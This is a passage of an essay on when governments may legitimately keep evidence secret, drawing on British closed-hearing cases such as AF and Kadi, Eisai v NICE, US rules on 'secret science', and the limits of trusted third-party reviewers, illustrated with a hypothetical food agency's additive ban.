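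This is an argument from effective government, like Madison's for the closed convention of 1787, and it has some merit. The problem is that it gets stronger as the decision gets more important. The Information Commissioner, Christopher Graham, observed that if ministers kept vetoing most orders to release Cabinet minutes, it was hard to see how the public could learn about the most significant meetings in less than thirty years. Those meetings would always count as exceptional, and the public could perhaps read only the minutes of minor ones.

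Mokrosinska's objection applies well here. The government that wanted the secrecy also judged whether the case was "exceptional", so the condition was less strict than it sounds. She concludes only that being necessary for good Cabinet government didn't make the secrecy legitimate, not that the minutes had to be released. The government could also have protected candour less drastically by releasing the arguments without the ministers' names, although in a small Cabinet people might have guessed who made them.

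### Unjustified, but not regretted

Suppose the law requires the food agency to publish every report within a week. The police tell the director that someone seems to be waiting for this one, and she withholds it. A month later, they arrest a man with a sack of the additive and a map of the reservoir. Most people would be glad that she broke the law, but few would want to change it so that directors could ignore it whenever they felt uneasy.

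The philosopher David Owen calls this vindication. An act is vindicated, though still unjustified, if nobody could justify it in advance but the people who did it have no reason, all things considered, to regret it. Mokrosinska extends the idea to state secrecy. The state may be vindicated in keeping a secret it had no authority to keep, she says, if the political community would not regret the secrecy despite the moral harm. Similarly, people often think that what a politician with dirty hands did was wrong, yet are relieved that he did it.

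One could object that the director must have used some rule to recognise her case as exceptional, and that we could write this rule into the law. Harel and Sharon reply that circumstances covered by a rule wouldn't be exceptional, and that we would then need another rule for when to apply that one. They would rather leave the law as it is and let courts spare the official afterwards, or let someone pardon her. Other legal scholars would leave it to the public to excuse her.

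This describes our feelings about the director quite well, but it doesn't help her when she has to decide, because she doesn't yet know whether there is a man with a sack. If there isn't, she has simply broken the law. It is also unclear whose regrets count. A community may look back contentedly on a secret that ruined a few of its members. And nobody can regret or approve of a secret that never comes out, so the official who most needs judging may escape judgment.

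### A right to look into it afterwards

Santoro and Kumar (2024), in *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment*, also rely on judgement after the event, but they give the person affected a right to it. Their main concern is surveillance. A woman whose phone the security service is tapping can still ring anyone and say what she likes. Nobody has forced her to do anything or told her anything false, but she lacks a fact she would want before deciding what to say. Santoro and Kumar call this secret interference.

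They argue that a right entitles you to as much of the available knowledge as possible about whatever may stop you from enjoying it. If this entitlement always held in full, the security service would have to warn the woman before tapping her phone, which would make the tap pointless. They therefore allow the entitlement to be met later. The interference is legitimate when she can assess the circumstances afterwards, and the government owes her a justification for it. They call this the right of assessment.

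Santoro and Kumar argue against writers who would simply balance liberty against security. When only the government holds the information, it also decides when the balance has shifted, and judges and legislators may have to take its word. Santoro and Kumar call secrecy that escapes proper oversight "unrestrained" and point out that it is often legal.

The right of assessment improves on vindication because the woman doesn't have to hope that her fellow citizens will take an interest in her case. Officials who know that she will eventually get to assess the tap also have the reason to be careful that Luban wanted them to have. But somebody has to tell her about the tap, since she can't ask to assess one she doesn't know about.

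The bakers already know about the ban, so they wouldn't have this difficulty. It is less certain that they have the right, because Santoro and Kumar write mainly about civil liberties and national security, and selling bread that keeps for a week may not be a civil liberty. But Santoro and Kumar do treat civil liberties as a model for rights in general, so one could extend the idea to the manufacturer, which could then examine the report once the danger had passed.

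Anthony, the conscript, has a much stronger claim, because the state is taking his freedom and perhaps his life. But if he dies in the war, he won't be able to assess the evidence. His parents could read the file and learn whether the cause was just.

### Secret rules

So far, the bakers have known the rule that the agency applies. Suppose the agency's lawyers have decided in a confidential memo that one extra stomach ache in ten million loaves counts as the "serious risk" that the statute requires. The bakers can still read the statute, but they can no longer tell from it how the agency will use its powers.

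This would be secret law. *The New Era of Secret Law*, from the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, describes law as binding standards for future conduct and counts it as secret whenever the public can't read it, even if some legislators can. The Roman emperor Caligula is said to have made his laws hard to read by writing them in tiny letters and hanging them on high pillars. According to *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018), secret rules, directives and interpretations have governed American surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings.

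One participant at a Senate hearing described by the Federation of American Scientists held that there was no such thing as secret law. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, who doubts that citizens can authorise what they know nothing about, made an influential attempt to define it. Nelson (2019) replies in *Secret Law Revisited* that law which is merely obscure isn't secret and needn't be a problem. A baker who has never looked up the regulations on flour dust has no grounds for complaint if they are in the library.

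Secret law is usually worse than secret evidence. The report concerns one additive, while the lawyers' memo affects every additive the agency tests. Keeping the memo secret also undermines the public debate that Thompson wanted, because people would be arguing about a rule the agency doesn't follow. And the agency has less reason to hide it, since publishing a definition of "serious" wouldn't help anyone poison a reservoir. Some rules are harder cases, such as the exact criteria for a terrorist watch list, because publishing them might help a terrorist stay off it.

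Secrecy can also make the law worse. When the National Security Agency began to intercept Americans' international communications without warrants, the Justice Department refused to show its legal justification to the agency's chief lawyer, who was unusually well placed to spot a mistake. The Brennan Center for Justice notes that many people now think the programme was illegal.

### Before, in part, or later

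Debate beforehand can settle which kinds of evidence an agency may withhold, but it can't show whether a particular piece of evidence is sound. Chinen recounts Gutmann and Thompson's discussion of the American case for invading Iraq, which rested partly on classified information. The administration argued with Congress and then at the United Nations for months, until the invasion cut the debate short. Its claims about Iraq's weapons and Iraq's links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States turned out to be false. People had debated at length without being able to check the facts, and even a perfect secrecy law passed years earlier wouldn't by itself have allowed them to.

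Partial disclosure reveals more of the facts. The agency could publish the report with the doses blacked out, or give the manufacturer a gist. A toxicologist might then notice that four of the five trials had found nothing. But she may need the information that the agency withholds. If the additive harms only people who eat forty loaves a day, the dose is the best argument against the ban, but it is also the number the agency has most reason to hide. The agency could say roughly how far the harmful dose exceeds what people normally eat, though this would also give a poisoner some information.

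The agency could also show the full report to a few people outside it. Writing about secret law, the Brennan Center calls such limited disclosure a partial solution, because the public still can't judge the law for itself when it votes or goes to court.

Publishing everything after a fixed time works best for secrets that become harmless, such as a battle plan once the battle is over or a plan to devalue the currency once the devaluation has happened. The doses of a poison stay dangerous to publish, so any single date for the agency's report would be too early for the doses or needlessly late for the names of the people who paid for the tests. The agency would do better to set different dates for different pages, and it might never release some of them.

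Long delays also weaken the effect on officials that Luban hoped for. A director of fifty-five won't worry much about what people will read when she is eighty-five, and by then there may be no one left who wants to read it. The additive's manufacturer would go through the report line by line next year, but in thirty years it may not exist. Bruno (2017) argues in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that disclosure alone often fails to achieve what its supporters promise, and that people need ways to challenge unjustifiable secrecy. Around the War of 1812, Congress passed three statutes on the occupation of disputed territory in Florida and didn't publish them until 1818. By then, Americans could no longer object in advance to what the statutes had set in motion.

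Delaying the release of evidence matters more when the resulting harm can't be undone. If the report comes out after five years and shows that the additive was safe, the legislature can lift the ban and compensate the manufacturer, but it can't do much for a baker who sold his shop in the meantime. If the agency had wrongly cleared a dangerous additive, the people who ate it would learn why they were ill, but the report would come too late to prevent their illness.

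When officials can't show their evidence in time, they can sometimes choose a reversible measure. The agency could make its ban temporary and let it lapse unless another laboratory gets the same result. Sending Anthony to war can't be made reversible in this way, because he could be killed. When a decision will kill people, disclosure can help them only if it comes first, which is when governments are most reluctant to disclose.

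Chinen advises asking the hardest questions when a government wants to go to war or restrict civil liberties, and heavily discounting its appeal to secrecy if the answers are poor. That would have been good advice in 2003. But legislators who follow it will occasionally vote against a just war like Anthony's, because the people who know why it is just can't tell them.

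## What have courts and regulators required when evidence stays secret?

Judges have to give some answer to a person who asks why the government has frozen his bank account. British and European judges have handled such cases since the 1990s, mostly in connection with terrorism, and have worked out fairly precisely the minimum the government must tell the person affected. Regulators of medicines and air pollution have faced a similar problem with confidential spreadsheets and health records.

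### Inside a closed hearing

Britain used to refer foreigners it wanted to deport on security grounds to an advisory panel, chaired by a senior judge, that read all the secret evidence. The person got only an outline of the case and had no right to a lawyer before the panel. The minister could ignore the panel's advice, which stayed secret. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1996 that this panel was no substitute for a court, as its later judgment in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) recounts. The court pointed to Canada, where a security-cleared lawyer questioned the witnesses while the person was out of the room. Britain copied the idea and called the lawyer a special advocate.

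A closed hearing about a terrorism suspect goes roughly like this.

1. The government's lawyers divide their evidence into open material, which the suspect may read, and closed material, which they ask the court to let them withhold.
2. A government law officer appoints a special advocate to represent the suspect's interests. For now, the advocate can talk freely to the suspect and his ordinary lawyers.
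3. The advocate reads the closed material. From then on, she may not communicate with the suspect or his lawyers about the case unless the court allows it, and the court has to tell the government that she has asked.
4. The suspect and his lawyers leave the room. The advocate argues that the government should disclose more, then cross-examines its witnesses on whatever remains closed.
5. The judge writes an open judgment and a closed one, and the suspect reads only the open one.

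Mr Justice Ouseley, who heard many of these cases, said that an advocate working alone can show that a source is unreliable, that two reports contradict each other or that the facts have an innocent explanation. But she can't supply an explanation that only the suspect knows. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quoted him in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009).

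Suppose the food agency defended its ban on the bread additive in a closed hearing. The manufacturer's special advocate could point out that four of the five trials had found nothing. But she wouldn't know that the manufacturer had recalled a batch in March because of a cleaning fluid, so she couldn't ask the company whether the fifth trial had used that batch.

### How specific must the accusation be?

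After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament let the government detain foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but couldn't deport. Several spent more than three years in high-security prisons or a secure hospital without trial. They could appeal to a special tribunal, which relied partly on closed evidence.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the government had good reasons for secrecy and that special advocates could help. But it held that they could help usefully only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to instruct them effectively. He didn't need the evidence itself. If the government said that he had attended a named training camp between certain dates, he could offer an alibi without knowing who had reported him.

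The court then considered each detainee individually. Two had left the country early on, and it grouped the other nine by what evidence they had been able to read.

| What the open material told the detainee | Detainees | Could he challenge it effectively? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purchases, documents and meetings, with names, dates and places | 5 | Yes |
| Large sums through his account, or money raised by fraud, but not the evidence linking the money to terrorism | 2 | No |
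| Membership of a named extremist group, in general terms | 2 | No |

The two men in the middle row knew a good deal. One could presumably have explained every payment into his account, but the accusation was that the money went to terrorists, and he had only the accusation itself to answer on that point.

### What if the secret case looks unanswerable?

By then, Britain had replaced detention with control orders, which at their most severe came close to house arrest. AF was under one, and the open case against him alleged links with Islamist extremists. He showed that his links with the people named were innocent. Everyone agreed that the remaining open evidence gave no reasonable ground for suspicion, so the case against him rested on the closed material.

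A judge who had read that material found one part of it so strong that he was "quite sure" no challenge could have succeeded. The government argued that telling AF more would make no difference. Nearly four months after the Strasbourg judgment, nine Law Lords rejected that argument. Lord Phillips held that the person must know enough to give effective instructions, "however cogent the case based on the closed materials may be". Lawyers call this minimum the gist.

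Lord Hoffmann agreed that Britain had to follow the Strasbourg court, but thought its decision was wrong. He recalled that seventeenth-century lawyers often cited God's asking Adam whether he had eaten from the tree, although God already knew. Asking Adam did no harm, he observed, but he thought that when disclosure would harm the public, a tribunal may reasonably ask whether it would make any difference. He accepted that seemingly unanswerable cases sometimes collapse, but said experienced lawyers know this is rare.

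Lord Justice Sedley had answered this argument in the court below, saying it was "seductively easy" to believe that a case has no answer when one has heard only one side. He observed that most lawyers have called an impressive witness and then watched ten minutes of good cross-examination discredit him.

Lord Phillips was closer to Lord Hoffmann than his conclusion suggests. The government needed only reasonable suspicion, and he thought able judges could usually tell when disclosure would make no difference. He still wanted a firm rule, partly because judges couldn't always tell and partly because people resent unexplained punishment. He added that the wider public needs to see justice done "rather than being asked to take it on trust".

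The ruling lets the government either disclose the gist of its secret material or stop relying on it, a scheme that Baroness Hale had proposed in an earlier case. The government loses the order only if it chooses to keep the material secret and can't prove its case without it. Baroness Hale also remarked that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, had found that they could disclose more than they first thought. Lord Hoffmann can fairly say that if 100 closed cases look unanswerable and two of the suspects could in fact explain themselves, freeing all 100 would be reckless, but the ruling doesn't require that.

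Sometimes the gist reveals the source, for instance if only two people attended a meeting and one was the informer. Lord Hope accepted that the government might lose a significant number of such cases. If so, he said, "the fact must simply be faced that the system is unsustainable".

These judges were ruling on fair hearings, a narrower matter than legitimacy, but they refused to accept that sufficient reasons in a closed file could make up for a hearing in which the person couldn't answer the case against them. AF won something close to what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, and it comes early enough to affect the outcome, which the right of assessment doesn't guarantee.

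### A reason that nobody has checked

Unlike the government in AF's case, the European Commission had no evidence against the man whose money it had frozen, a Saudi businessman named Yassin Abdullah Kadi. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, the United Nations had put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union had followed. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze because nobody had given Kadi any evidence or even the reasons for it, according to Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013).

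The Commission then sent him a summary of reasons from the UN and kept him on the list. It admitted that it had seen only the summary.

In its second *Kadi* judgment (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the authority must give a person under sanctions the summary of reasons, let him reply, and examine his reply carefully and impartially. If he sues, the authority must show that at least one reason is true and sufficient by itself to support the decision. It can't use secrecy as a ground for withholding evidence from the judges. If it won't or can't give them the evidence, they must decide without it.

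If the judges agree that some of the evidence has to stay hidden from the person, they must consider whether his inability to comment on it makes it less convincing. This is sensible, because a laboratory record is weaker evidence when the manufacturer has never had a chance to explain it than when the manufacturer has tried to explain it and failed.

The summary gave five reasons for listing Kadi. One was that firms of his in Albania had funnelled money to extremists. The court found this too vague because the summary didn't name the firms or the extremists or give a date. The other four reasons were specific enough to answer, and he had answered them in detail. One was that people might have met at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares to plan an attack. He produced auditors' reports on the bank, and the Commission produced no evidence of any such meeting. Another reason concerned a man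 he had hired in 1992. The court thought this might have justified listing him at first, but couldn't justify keeping him listed after 2008 without further support.

Kadi won because nobody had substantiated the reasons given against him. The court expressly held that his not seeing evidence the Commission also lacked did not by itself infringe his rights.

Suppose a foreign regulator sends our food agency a single page saying that an additive damages the liver, and the agency bans the additive on that basis. Giving the manufacturer the page would provide much of the disclosure that AF won. Under *Kadi*, a court must also ask for the liver studies, and the ban fails if the court receives none and the manufacturer has a decent reply. Otherwise each body could rely on the one before it without anyone having read the studies.

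### The advocates lose patience

All this relies heavily on special advocates, who have become some of the system's severest critics. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) describes them as the only lawyers in closed proceedings who don't act for the government. In June 2021, special advocates made a joint submission to an official review led by Sir Duncan Ouseley, the former judge who had described the limits of their role.

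Parliament had required that review as soon as practicable after June 2018. The government appointed Ouseley in February 2021 and published his report in November 2022. He made 20 recommendations, some of them urgent. The government still hadn't replied by April 2024, when 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, said they couldn't in good conscience accept new cases. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they accepted that closed hearings can't be entirely fair, but objected to unfairness that better support and facilities would have prevented. Their pay rates hadn't changed since 2001.

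The government replied on 29 May 2024, which the Law Gazette pointed out was the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. *The Government response to the independent report* argued that the procedure properly balances fair and open justice against national security, and said Ouseley's report had made this very clear. McCullough (2024), who had been one of the special advocates in the *AF* litigation fifteen years earlier, was profoundly disappointed in *Washed-up*. The government had rejected four of the recommendations and, according to the UK Human Rights Blog, hadn't consulted the advocates. One of the four would have let them attend mediation, where Ouseley saw a potential for unfairness in their absence.

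The government reasonably argues that somebody must protect its sources, and a badly supported advocate is still better for the suspect than none. But only people who attend the closed hearings can check whether the procedure works as described, and the suspect can't complain about an argument that his advocate had no time to prepare. So when most of the advocates say the safeguard isn't working properly, outsiders have little evidence to the contrary.

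In January 2026, Government Legal Department staff entered a special advocate's office and took papers from her safe, some of them legally privileged. She had received closed documents in one case and used them to argue successfully for disclosure in another. Matrix Chambers, which acted for the claimant in the second case, reports in *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* that the instruction to take the papers came from lawyers at MI6.

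In June 2026, Mr Justice Chamberlain ruled that an advocate may normally use closed documents only in the case for which she received them. She may still use what she knows to identify a breach of the government's duties in another case, but she needs the court's permission if the government objects. He declined to find that MI6 had acted for an improper purpose, but found the officials' conduct unsatisfactory in five respects. He also found that there had never been any basis for suggesting that the advocate in the case had acted improperly.

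### How often does it happen?

The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed hearings to civil claims generally. A judge may allow one if open proceedings would require someone to disclose material that would damage national security, and if a closed procedure is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. To get one, the food agency would need to persuade a judge that disclosing its doses would damage national security. The High Court has since held that judges in judicial review cases can use this statutory power alongside their older inherent power, as the Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* explains.

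Courts don't guarantee a gist in every case. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer claiming discrimination had no absolute right to one. He had lost his security clearance after the police arrested two of his relatives. He stood to lose a job rather than his liberty, and he was the one suing. That distinction may not satisfy people who have lost a career for reasons they can't discover.

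Between June 2024 and June 2025, parties made 13 applications for closed procedures under the 2013 Act, 12 of them by the Secretary of State. Judges granted 16, including some from earlier years, and revoked none. These figures, from the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026), exclude closed hearings under other laws, such as those on deportation and on the measures that replaced control orders.

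The cases are few but varied, and include damages claims over alleged state agents in Northern Ireland, an injunction against the BBC, and companies' challenges to orders under a law on national security and investment. The latest report also lists the individual cases, as Ouseley recommended. It appeared about a year after the period it covers, and the Ministry of Justice took more than nineteen months to produce the previous one. Ouseley had thought six months might be the most the Act allowed.

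### The spreadsheet that nobody could run

Companies and regulators also withhold evidence that has nothing to do with security. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised the health service in England and Wales on which treatments were worth their cost. In 2006, it recommended donepezil and two similar drugs for moderate Alzheimer's disease but not for mild cases. Eisai, which held the licence for donepezil, challenged the guidance in court.

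NICE's conclusion depended on an economic model, a spreadsheet that estimated what the health service would pay for each additional year of life in good health. A small change in one assumption can greatly change such an estimate. If a drug costs an extra £1,000 per patient and gives the equivalent of 0.025 years in good health, the cost per year is £40,000. If the benefit is 0.05 years, the cost is £20,000. NICE usually looked favourably on treatments below £20,000 and became more reluctant above £30,000, so this difference could decide whether patients got the drug.

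NICE had sent Eisai and the other consultees a read-only copy of the model, so they couldn't change an assumption and see how the result changed. NICE argued that this was transparent enough, that the model was confidential, and that dealing with consultees' recalculations would take extra time and money.

In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), the Court of Appeal ruled for the company, holding that fairness required NICE to disclose the working version of the model. English law requires a public body that consults people to give them enough information for an intelligent response. Lord Justice Richards acknowledged that NICE had been remarkably open about almost everything else. But the model was central to its decision, and companies that couldn't run it were at a significant disadvantage in testing its reliability. He found some of NICE's reasons for secrecy unsound and the rest too weak to justify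 it.

The drug company, Eisai, thus received fuller disclosure than AF, although AF had far more to lose. The court could give Eisai the whole spreadsheet because disclosure carried little risk. NICE could ask companies to keep the model confidential, but nobody would expect a suspected terrorist to keep an informer's name secret.

Getting the model did not guarantee Eisai the result it wanted. NICE did not extend its recommendation to mild Alzheimer's until 2011, after a new review with further evidence.

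### Reasons for everyone

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a standard for such decisions in the 1990s, when American insurers were refusing to pay for expensive treatments. Reasonable people disagree about whether to spend money on a small chance of helping one patient or on treating many patients' sore hips, and no agreed principle settles the question. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what would make the process fair enough for those who lose out to accept the decision. They called their answer "accountability for reasonableness".

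It has four conditions. The decision-maker must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people consider relevant to meeting patients' needs within limited resources. People must be able to appeal, and the decision-maker must be ready to revise its decision in light of new evidence or arguments. Finally, somebody has to enforce these conditions.

NICE has drawn on this account in describing its principles. Its read-only model probably satisfied the publicity condition, because anyone could learn that NICE thought the drugs too expensive for the benefit they gave in mild cases. A daughter looking after her father could understand that reason and object that the model undervalued her time. She couldn't tell whether the estimate was right, but the publicity condition doesn't require that.

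The right to appeal requires more than this, because a company can't easily bring new evidence against a calculation it can't repeat. One could therefore read *Eisai* as an account of what the appeals condition requires when the reason is a number. Daniels and Sabin want everyone to have the reasons, and the court wanted those whom NICE consulted to be able to check them. The food agency could meet both demands by publishing a plain account of why it banned the additive and giving the manufacturer's scientists the trial data under a promise of confidentiality.

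### When openness hides the evidence

A simpler remedy for secret evidence is to forbid regulators from using it. Between 2014 and 2017, the US House of Representatives passed several bills to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on science whose data weren't public, but none became law. The agency's head, Scott Pruitt, proposed a similar rule in 2018, promising to end the era of "secret science".

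There is a respectable argument for this. Pollution rules cost companies and their customers a lot of money, and published studies sometimes contain mistakes that only the original data would reveal. People who pay for a rule can reasonably ask to see the evidence for it, as the bakers do.

Some of the best evidence about pollution comes from private health records. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on more than 8,000 adults whom they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After allowing for smoking and other risks, they found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. They had promised the participants confidentiality, and removing names might not have protected their identities, since a date of death and a small town can identify a person. Under a strict public-data rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency would have had to set the study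 aside because the researchers kept the records confidential.

Yet independent scientists had reanalysed the confidential data and, in 2000, broadly confirmed the findings. The Health Effects Institute, which the government and the car industry jointly fund, arranged the reanalysis. Checking by proxy raises problems of its own, but this case shows that outsiders can test data without making it public.

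The rule that the agency issued in January 2021 was milder than the bills. It required officials to give greater weight to studies whose data on dose and response were available for independent validation, and it allowed the agency's head to make exceptions. A federal judge in Montana ruled that it went beyond internal procedure, contrary to the agency's claim. On 1 February he struck it down at the request of the agency, which was by then under a new president.

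President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It tells federal agencies to publish the data and models they hold behind influential scientific findings, as far as the law allows, with exceptions for personal, commercial and security information. Agencies may still rely on private data, but critics fear that officials will use the order to discount health studies that can't be fully open. Its effect will depend largely on how agencies apply the exceptions. The White House science office sent them guidance the following month.

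A strict public-data rule would also change who benefits from secrecy. If the food agency had to ignore any report it couldn't publish, it would have to allow the additive because the evidence of its toxicity was too dangerous to publish. The manufacturer would benefit, and shoppers would go on eating the additive in their bread. Such a rule would go further than *Kadi*, where judges disregarded a reason if nobody would substantiate it even to them, because it would exclude evidence that experts had examined and confirmed but couldn't show to everyone.

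### The people outside the courtroom

Apart from the public-data rules, these requirements mainly protect someone with a case to answer. AF must be told the gist, Kadi can demand that the authorities substantiate their reasons, and Eisai can run the model. Each can then challenge the decision. Other people benefit indirectly, because a government that expects a serious challenge will probably prepare its evidence more carefully.

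The public can also read the open judgments. The Law Lords declined to look at the secret evidence against AF, and Lord Hope explained that a final court's judgments must be open to everyone, including the suspect. Readers can therefore learn what the law requires, but not whether AF was dangerous. Lower courts still write closed judgments, and the UK Human Rights Blog reports that the special advocates have asked for a proper database of them.

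The gist rule is harder to apply when someone sues on the public's behalf. The Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged the government's licences for exporting military equipment to Saudi Arabia, and the courts gave open and closed judgments in 2017 and 2019. The campaigners had no allegations against them to answer. They still won in the Court of Appeal in 2019, because ministers had not tried to reach conclusions about whether Saudi-led forces had already broken the laws of war. The court could explain this fault in the government's method without publishing the intelligence.

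Public inquiries raise the problem even more plainly, because they exist to find out what happened. The Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the applications for the appointment of special advocates* concerns an investigation into whether the British state could have prevented a car bomb that killed 29 people in 1998. The inquiry can hear evidence in closed session. Bereaved families want to know whether the authorities could have saved their relatives. A right to hear the gist of an accusation and answer it doesn't give them that, because nobody accuses them.

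The bakers are somewhere in between. If the agency had consulted them about the ban, they could cite *Eisai* and ask for enough of the evidence to respond intelligently, though a court might well let the agency keep the doses secret. The shoppers would get the agency's published reasons. Anthony, the conscript, has more at stake than any of them, but the government isn't alleging that he did anything, so it could truthfully tell him there is no case against him and still send him to the front.

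## Can a trusted third party examine the evidence for the public?

The bakers can't read the food agency's report, but somebody could read it for them. Lazar's publicity requirement faces the objection that some decision systems stop working once people know how they work. For example, businesses would cheat if they knew exactly how a search engine ranked them. Lazar replies that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, but can give them to its representatives. He thinks an army that uses AI should explain its targeting "in a secure environment" to the people whom civilians have entrusted with overseeing it, rather than to the enemy, and that this secrecy doesn't weaken the duty to explain.

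The agency might show its full report to a legislative committee, a judge, or a toxicologist it has chosen. Any of them could act as a trusted third party, meaning someone outside the agency who sees the confidential evidence and reports on it without disclosing it. Despite the name, it is often unclear whether anyone should trust them.

### What would the bakers get back?

Lazar bases the publicity requirement on accountability, equality and authorisation, and a third party restores some of these better than others.

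Accountability is the easiest for a third party to provide. If a technician mixed up the samples, a reviewer with the test records could find out. But someone also needs the power to act on the error. A judge may be able to strike down the ban, and a committee can question the director or propose changing the law. The toxicologist can tell the director that she is wrong, but he can't make her do anything about it.

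The bakers regain some equality if the director has to answer to someone who has to answer to them. Committee members do, because they must face the voters. A judge is much harder to remove, but she gives the director no special standing in her court and explains her rulings at least partly in public. If the agency picks its own toxicologist, however, the bakers only get another person above them with access to information they are denied.

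For authorisation, Lazar wants an audit trail that shows who made a decision, who gave that person the authority to make it, and so on back to the people. The committee's trail is short because voters elected its members. The judge's trail runs through the law that created her court. The toxicologist's trail ends with the director, who chose a personal contact. AI companies leave a similar gap when they show unpublished evidence to an evaluator they invited, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

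Lazar's example of a broken trail is online copyright. Governments have left platforms to remove pirated material, and platforms remove too much because that protects them from liability. In effect, he says, they are rewriting copyright law without permission. A toxicologist who reviews bans could do the same to the food statute. If he confirms a ban only when he thinks the danger is worth the trouble, he is deciding what "serious risk" means, which the legislature never authorised him to do. The legislature could, however, authorise a toxicologist to review bans by passing a law that specifies who appoints him and what question he has to answer.

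A reviewer who acts for the public doesn't represent the manufacturer, so the manufacturer still has no chance to answer the case against its product. Even the special advocates in British courts, who do represent the person affected, can't ask that person about the secret evidence. Review by a third party also doesn't give anyone the right of assessment that Santoro and Kumar defend. They describe John Graham, a former security official whom the American authorities put on their no-fly list without warning or charge. If a committee had read his file and approved the decision, other passengers might have felt reassured, but Graham still wouldn't have known what allegations to answer.

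### Who watches the committee?

The political theorist Rahul Sagar has written the best-known criticism of this kind of oversight. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), he calls it "mediation", because citizens ask legislators and judges to examine secret information on their behalf. He doesn't think it is undemocratic in principle for these overseers to work in secret, because citizens can choose to create such an institution without watching everything it does.

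Sagar has practical doubts about relying on an overseer, because ministers and their officials run the security services from day to day and so have a good deal of control over what the overseer learns. Alberto Gonzales, an American attorney general, said that warrantless surveillance had been "extremely helpful" against terrorism, but that he couldn't give examples because the programme was classified. To test this claim, a committee would have to ask Gonzales's colleagues for the examples. Sagar makes a similar complaint about letting officials judge how much harm disclosure would do, which he compares to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

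Sagar took the argument further in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). According to Georgetown University's summary, he thinks that legislators and judges often defer to the executive because they lack the relevant information and can't tell what harm disclosure would cause. Santoro and Kumar see such deference in a federal court's dismissal of a challenge to the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen. An American drone killed him in Yemen in 2011, and his family and civil liberties groups brought the case.

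The CIA's review of *Secrets and Leaks* points out that selected members of Congress receive regular intelligence briefings but can't lawfully disclose what they hear, or investigate it in public, unless something else brings the matter to light. The public therefore can't tell whether a briefed member is satisfied or appalled. If overseers have to work in secret, the public can't check them any better than it can check the officials they oversee.

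Asking a third party to examine the evidence starts a regress. The bakers don't trust the agency, so the legislature appoints a committee, which announces that the ban is sound. But the bakers don't know whether its members read the report carefully. The legislature could appoint a second committee to watch the first, but the bakers would have the same doubts about that one, and each new reader makes it more likely that the dose will become public.

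According to the New Statesman (2013), Sagar thinks whistleblowing by individuals is the best credible check on state secrecy. He distinguishes it from leaking, which is anonymous and, if it happens too often, makes everything secret look like a conspiracy. A laboratory assistant could reveal under her own name that four of the agency's five trials had found nothing, without mentioning the dose. This would be very useful to the bakers, but they can't count on it. If nobody in the laboratory speaks up, that may be because nothing is wrong, or because the staff can't risk losing their jobs.

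The regress would be a decisive objection only if the bakers needed certainty. Shareholders can't count the stock in a company's warehouses, so they rely on auditors, even though they don't watch the auditors work. They can do this because auditors sign their names, can lose their licences, and occasionally refuse to approve the accounts. The bakers do eventually have to see something for themselves, but it can be the reviewer's behaviour instead of the evidence she read.

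### Where can the checking stop?

A public appointment would help the bakers decide whether to trust the reviewer. If legislators question her at an open hearing, the bakers can learn who she is, who used to employ her and whom to blame if she proves a bad choice. Stirnimann argues in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy* that anyone who decides to conceal information should be accountable at least to "another pair of eyes" unconnected with the concealing authority.

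The public learns more from reviewers with opposed interests than from reviewers with similar ones. Suppose the manufacturer nominates one toxicologist and a consumers' association nominates another, and both promise to keep the doses secret. The manufacturer's nominee has an interest in finding the ban baseless. If he reads the report and says that the additive is dangerous, the bakers learn a great deal without seeing the report themselves. If the two disagree, the bakers at least know that the evidence is open to dispute. Two reviewers who trained in the same laboratory and hope to work for the agency would be less useful. Pozen describes deep secrets as shared by people who are "similarly situated", and similar reviewers may miss the same things.

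In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) looks for less obvious checks on secrecy, such as local governments and foreign allies. Allies have their own reasons to demand accurate information and legal operations, but they also have reasons not to check too hard, such as wanting to keep receiving intelligence. A foreign food regulator would perhaps be a better check on the additive, because it has its own shoppers to protect and could run its own trials.

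Party politics also supplies opposed interests, though less reliably. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, warns that partisanship can undermine a review after the event even when the information is available. If every member from the governing party backs the ban and every opposition member rejects it, the bakers can't tell from the split whether the evidence supports the ban. They have more reason to trust an opposition member who says it does. *Too Many Secrets* criticises existing intelligence oversight for giving priority to democratic assumptions. A properly elected committee may still lack the expertise to read a dose-response curve.

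A published record helps the public judge reviewers of every kind. Without helping a poisoner, the reviewer could publish how many bans she examined, how many she confirmed, whether the agency refused her anything, and which of her verdicts later proved wrong.

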